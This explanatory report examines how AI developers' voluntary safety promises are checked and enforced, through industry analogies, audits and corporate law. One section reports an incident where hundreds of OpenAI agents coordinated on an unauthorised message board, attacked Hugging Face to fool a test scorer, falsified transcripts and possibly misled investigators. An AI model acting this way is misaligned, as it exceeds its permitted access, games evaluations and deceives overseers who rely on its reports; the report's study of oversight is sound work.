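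Suppose that signing a promise brings a benefit of 3 and that getting caught breaking it brings a penalty of 10. Sincere executives break it 10% of the time and insincere ones 60%. If outsiders notice every breach, the average penalty is 1 for sincere executives and 6 for insincere ones, so only the sincere sign. If outsiders notice a third of breaches, the average penalty for insincere executives falls to 2 and everyone signs, so outsiders can't tell from a signature who is sincere. With these numbers, the promise is informative only if outsiders notice more than half of all breaches. A promise to publish a report on launch day is therefore a better signal than a promise to weigh benefits carefully, because outsiders can more easily see whether it was broken.

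Voluntary practices also let governments see how a rule works before imposing it. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's first edition influenced the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which companies first wrote voluntarily. Mittelstadt worries that promises also give governments a reason to put off regulating. A promise may both delay a law and improve it.

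### Chemical companies that regulated themselves

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its six codes contain more than 100 management practices, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify an amount. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

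King and Lenox tested the programme using records of toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. They covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared plants of similar size in the same branch of the industry:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and branch

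Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and King and Lenox found no evidence that they improved faster afterwards. In some calculations, members improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left, so this test relied on few cases. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have advertised a large reduction and credited the programme, although non-members were doing at least as well.

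In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt more directly with the fact that companies chose whether to join. They used factors that helped predict membership but that they assumed did not otherwise affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the association before the programme existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase was equal to more than three years of progress.

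*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found the opposite for accidents. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66. The paper also estimated a fall of 5.75 for accidents that involved process safety or violations of the codes. If these are a subset of all accidents, they could fall by more than the total only if other accidents increased, so the exact sizes deserve little confidence. All three estimates point towards fewer accidents, though.

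Perhaps the results differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while a slow leak costs the company little. Similarly, a developer has its own reasons to keep a promise to protect its models from thieves, but fewer to keep a promise to study harms to people who aren't its customers.

The programme made outside certification compulsory from 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King says effective programmes need impartial evaluation, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. But certification by itself seems to have achieved little. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification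 on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

If a code requires a plant to have a waste-reduction programme but sets no target, certifiers can confirm that the programme exists but cannot fail the plant for barely reducing its waste. They may also lack the power to punish. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which another scholar had judged highly successful. The nuclear industry's own institute twice gave its assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can find out how each company is performing and impose sanctions.

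### Companies that promised to serve everyone

In August 2019 the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a statement by their association, the Business Roundtable. The statement committed them to delivering value to employees, communities and others as well as shareholders. It is about as vague as an AI developer's mission, and neither carries a penalty for breaking it.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 of the signatories with 3,961 other public companies, weighted to resemble the signatories as a group in size, profitability, debt and other respects. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have broken a federal rule in a given year. Just over half of the weighted sample had a violation, which implies rates of roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for the rest. Signatories also emitted more carbon per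 dollar of revenue and spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying.

The gap in violations didn't shrink after the signatories signed, which is more telling than the gap itself. The gap alone doesn't prove that they were hypocrites, since even companies of similar size can differ in how many factories inspectors visit. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no improvement in the signatories' violations relative to the others when they compared 2018 with 2020, or when they used two years on each side to reduce the influence of the pandemic. Other research they cite found that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval before signing, which suggests the executives weren't planning a change of strategy.

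Dammann and Lawrence reached a more favourable conclusion about the same statement. They found that signatories had better environmental and social ratings in 2019, and that signing predicted further improvement in how companies treated employees and communities. But they used commercial ratings, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal point to evidence that these track how much a company discloses rather than whether it obeys the law. If so, a company could raise its rating by publishing a longer report. The two studies measure different things, and violations are a better indicator of whether workers are safer.

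Dammann and Lawrence also found that signatories were slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. This evidence, which doesn't depend on ratings, suggests that signing did reveal something about a company's values, but it doesn't show that signing changed them.

### Giving programmers a code of ethics

Promises and principles might work by influencing the employees who read them. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with 63 students and 105 professional developers. They asked each person to imagine joining a company and respond to 11 dilemmas about matters such as collecting users' data. A randomly chosen group read a short version of the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional body. The others were told only that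 the company had strong ethical standards. Reading the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any of the dilemmas.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced diesel cars' emissions when it detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics (43%) were willing to build such software, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points lower to 24 points higher for those who had seen the code. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed the effect even if the code dissuaded one programmer in ten.

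McNamara and colleagues' study compared a detailed code with a general statement about ethics, and tested the effect of reading the code once, not of working under it for years. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that found no discernible effect from the mere existence of a code, but some effect where organisations built it into their culture and actively enforced it. Knowing about a real case may do more than reading a code. In the McNamara study, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them was willing to build the software. But these students may already have paid more attention to ethics, since the study didn't assign anyone to learn about the scandal.

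### Transparency scores that rose and fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has run three times. It rates companies' disclosures out of 100, with one point for each indicator.

| Edition | Companies | Change in method | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers collected public information | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted their own reports | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised indicators; some companies scored for the first time | 40 |

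The rise in 2024 is partly real, since companies disclosed new information in the reports they submitted and set up internal processes to produce them. But the reports could also have contributed to the rise by making already public information easier for the researchers to find. The index carries no penalty, so the real part of the rise is some evidence that a named outsider can change what companies do by asking specific questions and publishing the answers.

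The fall to 40 is weaker evidence that companies became more secretive. Suppose ten companies each score 58, and the researchers replace four of them with newcomers that average 13. The average falls to 40, although the other six disclose as much as before. Stricter indicators would lower it further. To measure the change in conduct, someone would have to score the disclosures of the companies in both editions by the same rules for both years.

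Pledges about elections were even harder to check. In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies promised to help stop deceptive AI content from misleading voters. The agreement did not set a common format for reporting progress or name anyone to verify it. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, reviewed the pledges in 2025 and criticised the lack of accountability.

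### Three promises that companies dropped, delayed or rewrote

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend the next four years dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. The promise was smaller than it sounded because it didn't include computing power OpenAI secured later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and used 1,500 over the four years, it owed the project 20 units, or 1.3% of what it used.

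The two leaders of the team responsible for this work left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research, and Sam Altman agreed that the company had "a lot more to do". That explanation leaves open how much computing power the work would get. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep the promise, but outsiders would need its internal records to check whether it had.

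Google had promised the White House a safety report for every significant new public release, but it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without one. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. Within days, however, anyone with a free account could use the model. Google published a short report about three weeks after the release. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a similar promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

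Even a three-week delay matters, because the public needs a safety report most when a model is new. Google's explanation also shows how a company can narrow a promise without changing its wording. If "experimental" releases don't count, the company can exempt a product that millions of people can use by calling it experimental.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its framework. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the framework's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

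thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. thezvi also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

### When a revision is learning and when it is retreat

Companies should sometimes revise their promises. Suppose a developer promised extra security for any model that passed a certain biology test, then found that the test measured only textbook knowledge. Dropping the requirement would reflect what the developer had learned about the danger. If it dropped the requirement because the security cost too much, the danger would be the same as before.

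Anthropic's two main reasons, competition and weak regulation, concern how much pausing would disadvantage the company and how much it would help, not how dangerous its models are. They could still justify the change. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2% when Anthropic keeps developing, but 3% when it pauses and a less careful rival takes the lead, pausing makes the world less safe. The weakness of this defence is that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a serious disadvantage, so a company that makes one should expect that disadvantage.

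A company could make changes to its promises more credible by stating in advance what would lead it to make them. "We will pause unless two rivals have released equally dangerous models" is a weaker promise than "we will pause", but anyone could check later whether the exception applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors, so it at least addresses the problem openly. Anthropic replaced a promise about how it would act with promises to disclose information through risk reports and outside review, which makes the company easier to monitor but constrains it less.

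It also matters who relied on the old promise. Some employees may have joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment, and some legislators may have seen less need for a law. If only those owed a commitment can release a company from it, Anthropic could not release itself simply by publishing a new version. Anthropic logs its changes and calls the policy a "living document", which gives people fair warning about future versions but is less help to those who relied on the first.

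A scorer can record withdrawals separately. Suppose a company had to act on ten promises and kept nine, but had withdrawn five others before they applied. Its record is 90% if the scorer ignores the withdrawn promises and 60% if each counts as a failure. Neither figure is right for every purpose, but a reader who sees only the 90% would not know that the company tends to withdraw promises before it has to act on them.

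### Would they have done it anyway?

Companies' scores against the White House commitments couldn't show whether a promise had changed anything or the company would have acted the same way without it. The basic way to separate the two is to compare how much signatories and similar non-signatories changed:

effect of promising = (signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before)

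Suppose signatories followed 12 of 20 safety practices before a pledge and 16 afterwards, while non-signatories went from 8 to 12. Both groups improved by four, so the estimated effect of the pledge is zero. This estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the pledge. Comparing the groups only afterwards would give an estimated effect of four practices, which is the same as the gap before the pledge.

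Few companies could serve as a comparison group, because most leading American developers signed the White House commitments. Researchers could instead compare practices within each company. The signatories promised to report on their models' capabilities and limits, but made no promise to disclose how much electricity training used. If reporting on limits improved after July 2023 and reporting on electricity did not, the promise may be the reason. But companies might have promised only improvements they were already making. Randomly choosing which developers to invite to make a promise first would solve that problem, but the study would need dozens of smaller companies, because five or six leading ones are too few for a reliable comparison.

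Promises can also influence companies that didn't make them. King and Lenox found that non-members cut their emissions faster after Responsible Care began, perhaps because the programme drew attention to them. If one developer's safety framework leads its rivals to write their own, that developer will look no better than the others, even though its promise improved them all.

When a company deletes a promise, researchers get another chance to test whether the promise affected its behaviour. If Anthropic's pause commitment constrained its decisions, the company should have become more willing to release models with unfinished protections after deleting the commitment in February 2026; otherwise, its decisions should look the same as before. But companies may delete a promise just when they are about to need the freedom, so a change in behaviour could also reflect new circumstances. To tell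 the difference, an investigator would need the company's internal records of which releases it considered delaying, why, and what it decided.

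## Independent checks: who looks, and at what

Outsiders can see a developer's internal records only if the developer agrees, so what an independent check can establish depends on how much access the developer gives. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading models had only the access that ordinary users have.

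### Four levels of access

| What the checker can see | A promise they can verify | A promise they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | To publish a safety report with each major release | To guard model weights against thieves |
| The released model | To label AI-generated pictures | To test the model for dangers before releasing it |
| An unreleased model | To let outsiders test models before release | To take the same care with models that only staff use |
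| Internal records and staff | To give a safety team a set share of computing power | To pause if a future model proves too dangerous |

Outsiders could see that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing, but they would learn much less from a company's published account of its own security, because the company could have left out the weak points.

A checker can use the released model to generate a hundred pictures and look for the labels. But the checker can't tell from the model whether the developer tested it before release, since a careless developer may get lucky and release something safe. The checker also may not know which version they are testing. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to weaker versions without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded.

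Pre-release access lets testers turn off a model's safety filters and see what it could do for someone who got past them. Testers rarely have more than a few weeks, and the developer chooses which model they see. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI started the cybersecurity test whose agents attacked Hugging Face. About 5% of the agents involved ran on Sol. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so even a perfect evaluation of Sol would not have covered them. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake "portfolio blindness".

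Internal records, if complete, could settle whether OpenAI's former safety team got the computing power it was promised, but they can't show what a company will do when a pause would cost it billions. Reviewers with deep access can also test whether a safeguard works, not just whether it exists. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI found new weaknesses there.

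### How a compliance review would run

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, explain how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The parties would first agree on the scope. A compliance review checks whether the company does what its framework says, while an adequacy review assesses whether doing so would be enough to control the danger. A company whose framework promises very little could easily pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

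They would also need the right reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and handle confidential information, but know little about advanced AI. Specialist evaluators like METR know more about AI but have less experience with the other two. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that a moderately ambitious company hire one of each.

The reviewer then has to turn the framework into things that can be scored. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) to stay accurate after a model's release. They break this into five controls, each of which gets a yes or a no:

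- two team members have the job of monitoring the safety case
- the engineer on call has a procedure for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting users' feedback
- staff review the threats every quarter
- staff meet to check the safety case after each release

Two reviewers would probably agree on these answers, but staff could hold every meeting and still overlook a new danger. Reviewers also usually test only a random selection of controls. If the company has neglected one of five controls, a reviewer who tests two has a 60% chance of missing the failure, and one who tests four has a 20% chance.

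An organisation chart would show who is responsible for the quarterly threat review, and reports of past reviews would show whether they took place. The reviewer could sit in on one to see whether staff take it seriously. Test results and system logs would show whether the threats staff discuss match what the model does. Each step gives the reviewer better evidence, but takes up more of the company's time and exposes more of its secrets.

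Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on the principle that AI companies should not assess their own work. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to describe how much confidence a result deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

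| Level | Duration | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | We found no evidence that this model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own rules for this release | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
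| 3. High | Years | The company has trained no large model in secret | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly several million a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly several million a year |

They recommend level 1 for all developers near the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The audits companies can buy now are therefore much better at detecting carelessness than at detecting lies.

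Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and senior executives, and giving the public at least the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. If the company writes the public summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair.

Homewood and colleagues are more permissive about a company's first review. In their "minimalist" version, an accounting firm reads high-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay releases to wait for the result. In their "comprehensive" version, reviewers use all the kinds of evidence described above, and they repeat the review every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain work until it complies in key areas. A company could call either version an independent review in a press release, so a reader needs the details before giving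 the company credit.

### What METR found at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, investigate how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the results. This was an incident investigation rather than a compliance review, but it shows what outsiders can learn from internal records.

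The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied some.

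The records changed the public account of the attack. People had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had first reported that its agents wanted to steal a test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The transcripts suggested that the agents' main motive was instead to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others.

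These findings suggest that OpenAI needs to monitor how agents influence one another, as well as checking individual agents for faults. Hundreds of agents joined in after reading each other's messages, whereas a single agent going wrong on its own might reasonably have led OpenAI to look for a rare fault.

The investigators also described the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, which OpenAI's own 37-page report left out, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues don't print the instructions in full, but they report that OpenAI told the agents to solve each task in one specified way and warned them that other ways would fail.

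OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection made it hard to estimate how many agents took part or what most of them were doing. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same method, which checks one set of records against another and so relies less on the company's assurance that nothing is missing. It can't rule out deception, however, because OpenAI supplied both sets.

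Some of the evidence was unreliable. Agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Because three people could not read so much material in six days, they also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found mistakes and overly charitable readings of the agents' behaviour in Sol's analysis, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

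The agreed scope left a larger gap because it excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' conduct but not judge OpenAI's, which is what matters for deciding whether OpenAI kept its safety promises.

Most of the public evidence on OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI. Forlini notes that, by OpenAI's account, the company took about a week to learn of the breach, and some early signals could have triggered a faster response. These admissions are believable because they are embarrassing. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also says it brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

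### Who pays, who asks and who can cut

Financial auditing shows how payment can compromise a checker. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron, and it was auditing some work it had helped design. Later American reforms reduced this conflict, but companies still pay their own auditors.

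Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. This would be hard to avoid in AI because there are so few leading developers. An auditor paid equally by the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, and by no one else, would get 11% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest studying other sources of money, such as insurers, regulators or a levy on the industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money when an auditor underestimates a risk. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations, including METR, that evaluate AI and could gain from wider auditing, so it helps that the paper treats payment as an unsolved problem.

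METR is funded mainly by donations. It doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI, which promotes audits, is less strict: its first $7.5 million included money from AI companies' employees, who, Brundage told The Decoder, "know where the bodies are buried". METR accepts free use of companies' models, and its investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of credits. It also needs companies to invite it back, and an evaluator that takes no fee may still hesitate to publish something that could end its access.

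The choice of questions can matter as much as money. A month before the report came out, METR proposed that investigators of such incidents ask what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives. The agreement with OpenAI covered the motives but not the training, and OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed. That question was reasonable, since the test's designers think 30% to 40% of its tasks may be impossible, and agents facing impossible tasks had more reason to cheat. But an investigator free to choose the questions would probably also have asked why OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop the agents.

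Developers can also limit what outside evaluators publish. METR did its early evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. By 2026 it had better terms. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms, but the investigators could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. They reported that it had not. They changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, and readers can't tell how much this softened the report.

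METR gave companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) a week early as a notice, not for their approval. But it had also offered them a "silent exit option", and it acknowledges that its need for good relationships influenced this offer. If the option works as its name suggests, it could distort the published results. For example, if six companies joined and the two with the worst results quietly left, the public would see four fairly good results and never learn about the other two.

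A commenter on a repost of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations, and a law to require it if companies refuse. The criticism of the terms is fair, although without OpenAI's cooperation the public would probably still not know how many agents took part.

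### Why companies limit access

Developers have some good reasons not to give auditors access to everything. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access customer data at the bank Capital One. A stolen copy of a leading model could do more damage than most stolen bank records.

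Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies can reduce the risk further by requiring auditors to work on site and by logging every file they open.

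Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the information that rivals want may be what a safety investigator needs. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Those details might help explain the model's behaviour. A company could show such details to an auditor who promised to publish only a conclusion, but the public would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

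Cost is a weaker excuse for the largest developers, since even a $1 million audit is a small expense for them. Their main burden may be the time of senior engineers and lawyers, or a delayed launch. Smaller companies have a stronger reason to object to the cost, because some of it stays the same however narrow the review is.

### A finding is not a penalty

An auditor may verify that a company broke a promise but have no power to act on the finding. External accountability requires someone outside the company who can make it explain its conduct, judge the explanation and impose a consequence. METR could ask OpenAI for records but could not force it to provide them, and METR could judge only what the agreement covered. OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of its tests, but it chose those changes itself.

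A company could give reviews consequences by promising to delay releases until it fixes whatever a reviewer finds. Homewood and colleagues discuss this option, but they would let the company first decide which findings it agrees with. A company under pressure to launch could then disagree with the findings that are expensive to fix.

Brundage and colleagues want a public body that could inspect AI auditors and withdraw their accreditation. This would punish bad auditors, but the consequences for developers that break promises would have to come from people who use the audit. An insurer could charge more, a hospital could buy from a rival, or a government could refuse to buy unaudited systems. Inside Anthropic, a critical report could go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Courts and regulators can act where a law requires an audit or a truthful report.

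Auditors can also take their evidence to lawmakers. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack and how to anticipate similar incidents. Unlike METR, senators can summon witnesses and write laws.

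## Enforcing a mission through company and charity law

Anthropic and OpenAI have written their missions into legal documents, which gives a few people outside management some power to defend those missions. Each is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic also has a trust meant to protect its mission, and OpenAI has a charity for the same purpose. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation with no such body.

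### What Delaware requires of directors

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in the charter. That benefit can be any positive effect, or reduced negative effect, on at least one group or interest other than the shareholders, so a company could choose one as narrow as supporting a local industry. Anthropic chose the long-term benefit of humanity.

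The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each of the three interests. Suppose a board can launch a model now and earn $5 billion, or spend six months fixing a fault that will hurt some users. It could choose either and say that it had balanced the interests. If someone sued, the court would ask whether the directors had informed themselves, whether they had a personal conflict of interest, and whether the decision was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who launched despite the fault would probably pass if they had read the safety team's memo, but might not if they had refused to read it.

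Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so a director who fails to balance the interests could owe no damages.

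At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has met the objectives. Because the board picks the standards, it could measure benefit to humanity by the number of free accounts and meet the requirement for facts with an accurate count. A company may use an outside standard, get an independent certificate or publish the statement, but Delaware requires none of these. The Fletcher School describes public benefit corporations as having to report every year to the public as well as to shareholders, which is stricter than the Delaware rule. Anthropic's plan to publish a report every year goes beyond its legal duty.

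Ortutay reports that experts interviewed by the Associated Press in November 2026 thought Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said the real test would come if the public benefit "becomes costly". The statute would do little to protect the public benefit in that case, since it allows a board to choose the profitable option as long as the choice isn't absurd.

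### Two million dollars to sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. Those who sue must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares are listed on a national stock exchange, owning $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%.

Anthropic moved from the first rule to the second in November 2026. Its last private funding round, in May, valued it at $965 billion, so 2% was worth $19.3 billion. It then sold shares to the public at $83 each, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and for a time on 19 November, the first day of trading, the company was worth more than $2 trillion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). A $2 million stake is 0.0002% of a company worth $1 trillion and 0.0001% of one worth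 $2 trillion. At the offer price, that stake is about 24,100 shares, and 200 people holding $10,000 of shares each could sue together.

Members of the public still cannot sue to enforce the mission. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. For example, a translator who lost work to Claude is part of the humanity that Anthropic is supposed to benefit, but she would need to own $2 million of shares before a court would hear her argument that the company had neglected it.

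Timing is another obstacle. The shares must be worth $2 million on the day the lawsuit starts, so a group with $2.2 million could lose its right to sue if a scandal cut the share price by 20%. A separate Delaware rule generally requires shareholders who sue on a company's behalf to have owned shares when the company did what they object to. Campaigners therefore can't wait for a bad decision before buying shares, although a foundation worried about AI could buy $3 million of shares now and hold them in case it wanted to sue later.

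The plaintiff would then have to win under a test that favours the directors. A hedge fund could also sue under the same section, because shareholders' financial interests are one of the three things that directors must balance. The fund might complain that a six-month delay had put humanity's interests too far ahead of investors'. Listing has made lawsuits about the balance much easier to start, but they could push the company towards either its mission or profit.

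### Anthropic's trust and who can overrule it

Shareholders may want profit more than safety, so Anthropic gave much of the power to choose its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no stake in Anthropic's profits. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public.

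In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | The other 49.9% |
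| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four directors, with an extra approval required for one of those seats, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The founders' single share is enough to decide that vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable indefinitely, and choose new trustees themselves. One of the five trustee positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

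The right to elect a majority of directors doesn't guarantee a majority on the board, because seats can be left empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. If the board had split along those lines over whether to release a model, the trust's side would have lost. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

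The trust also has no general power to block a launch or sale itself. It receives advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and its main remedy is to choose different directors. The directors it chooses have the same legal duty as the others, which includes weighing shareholders' financial interests.

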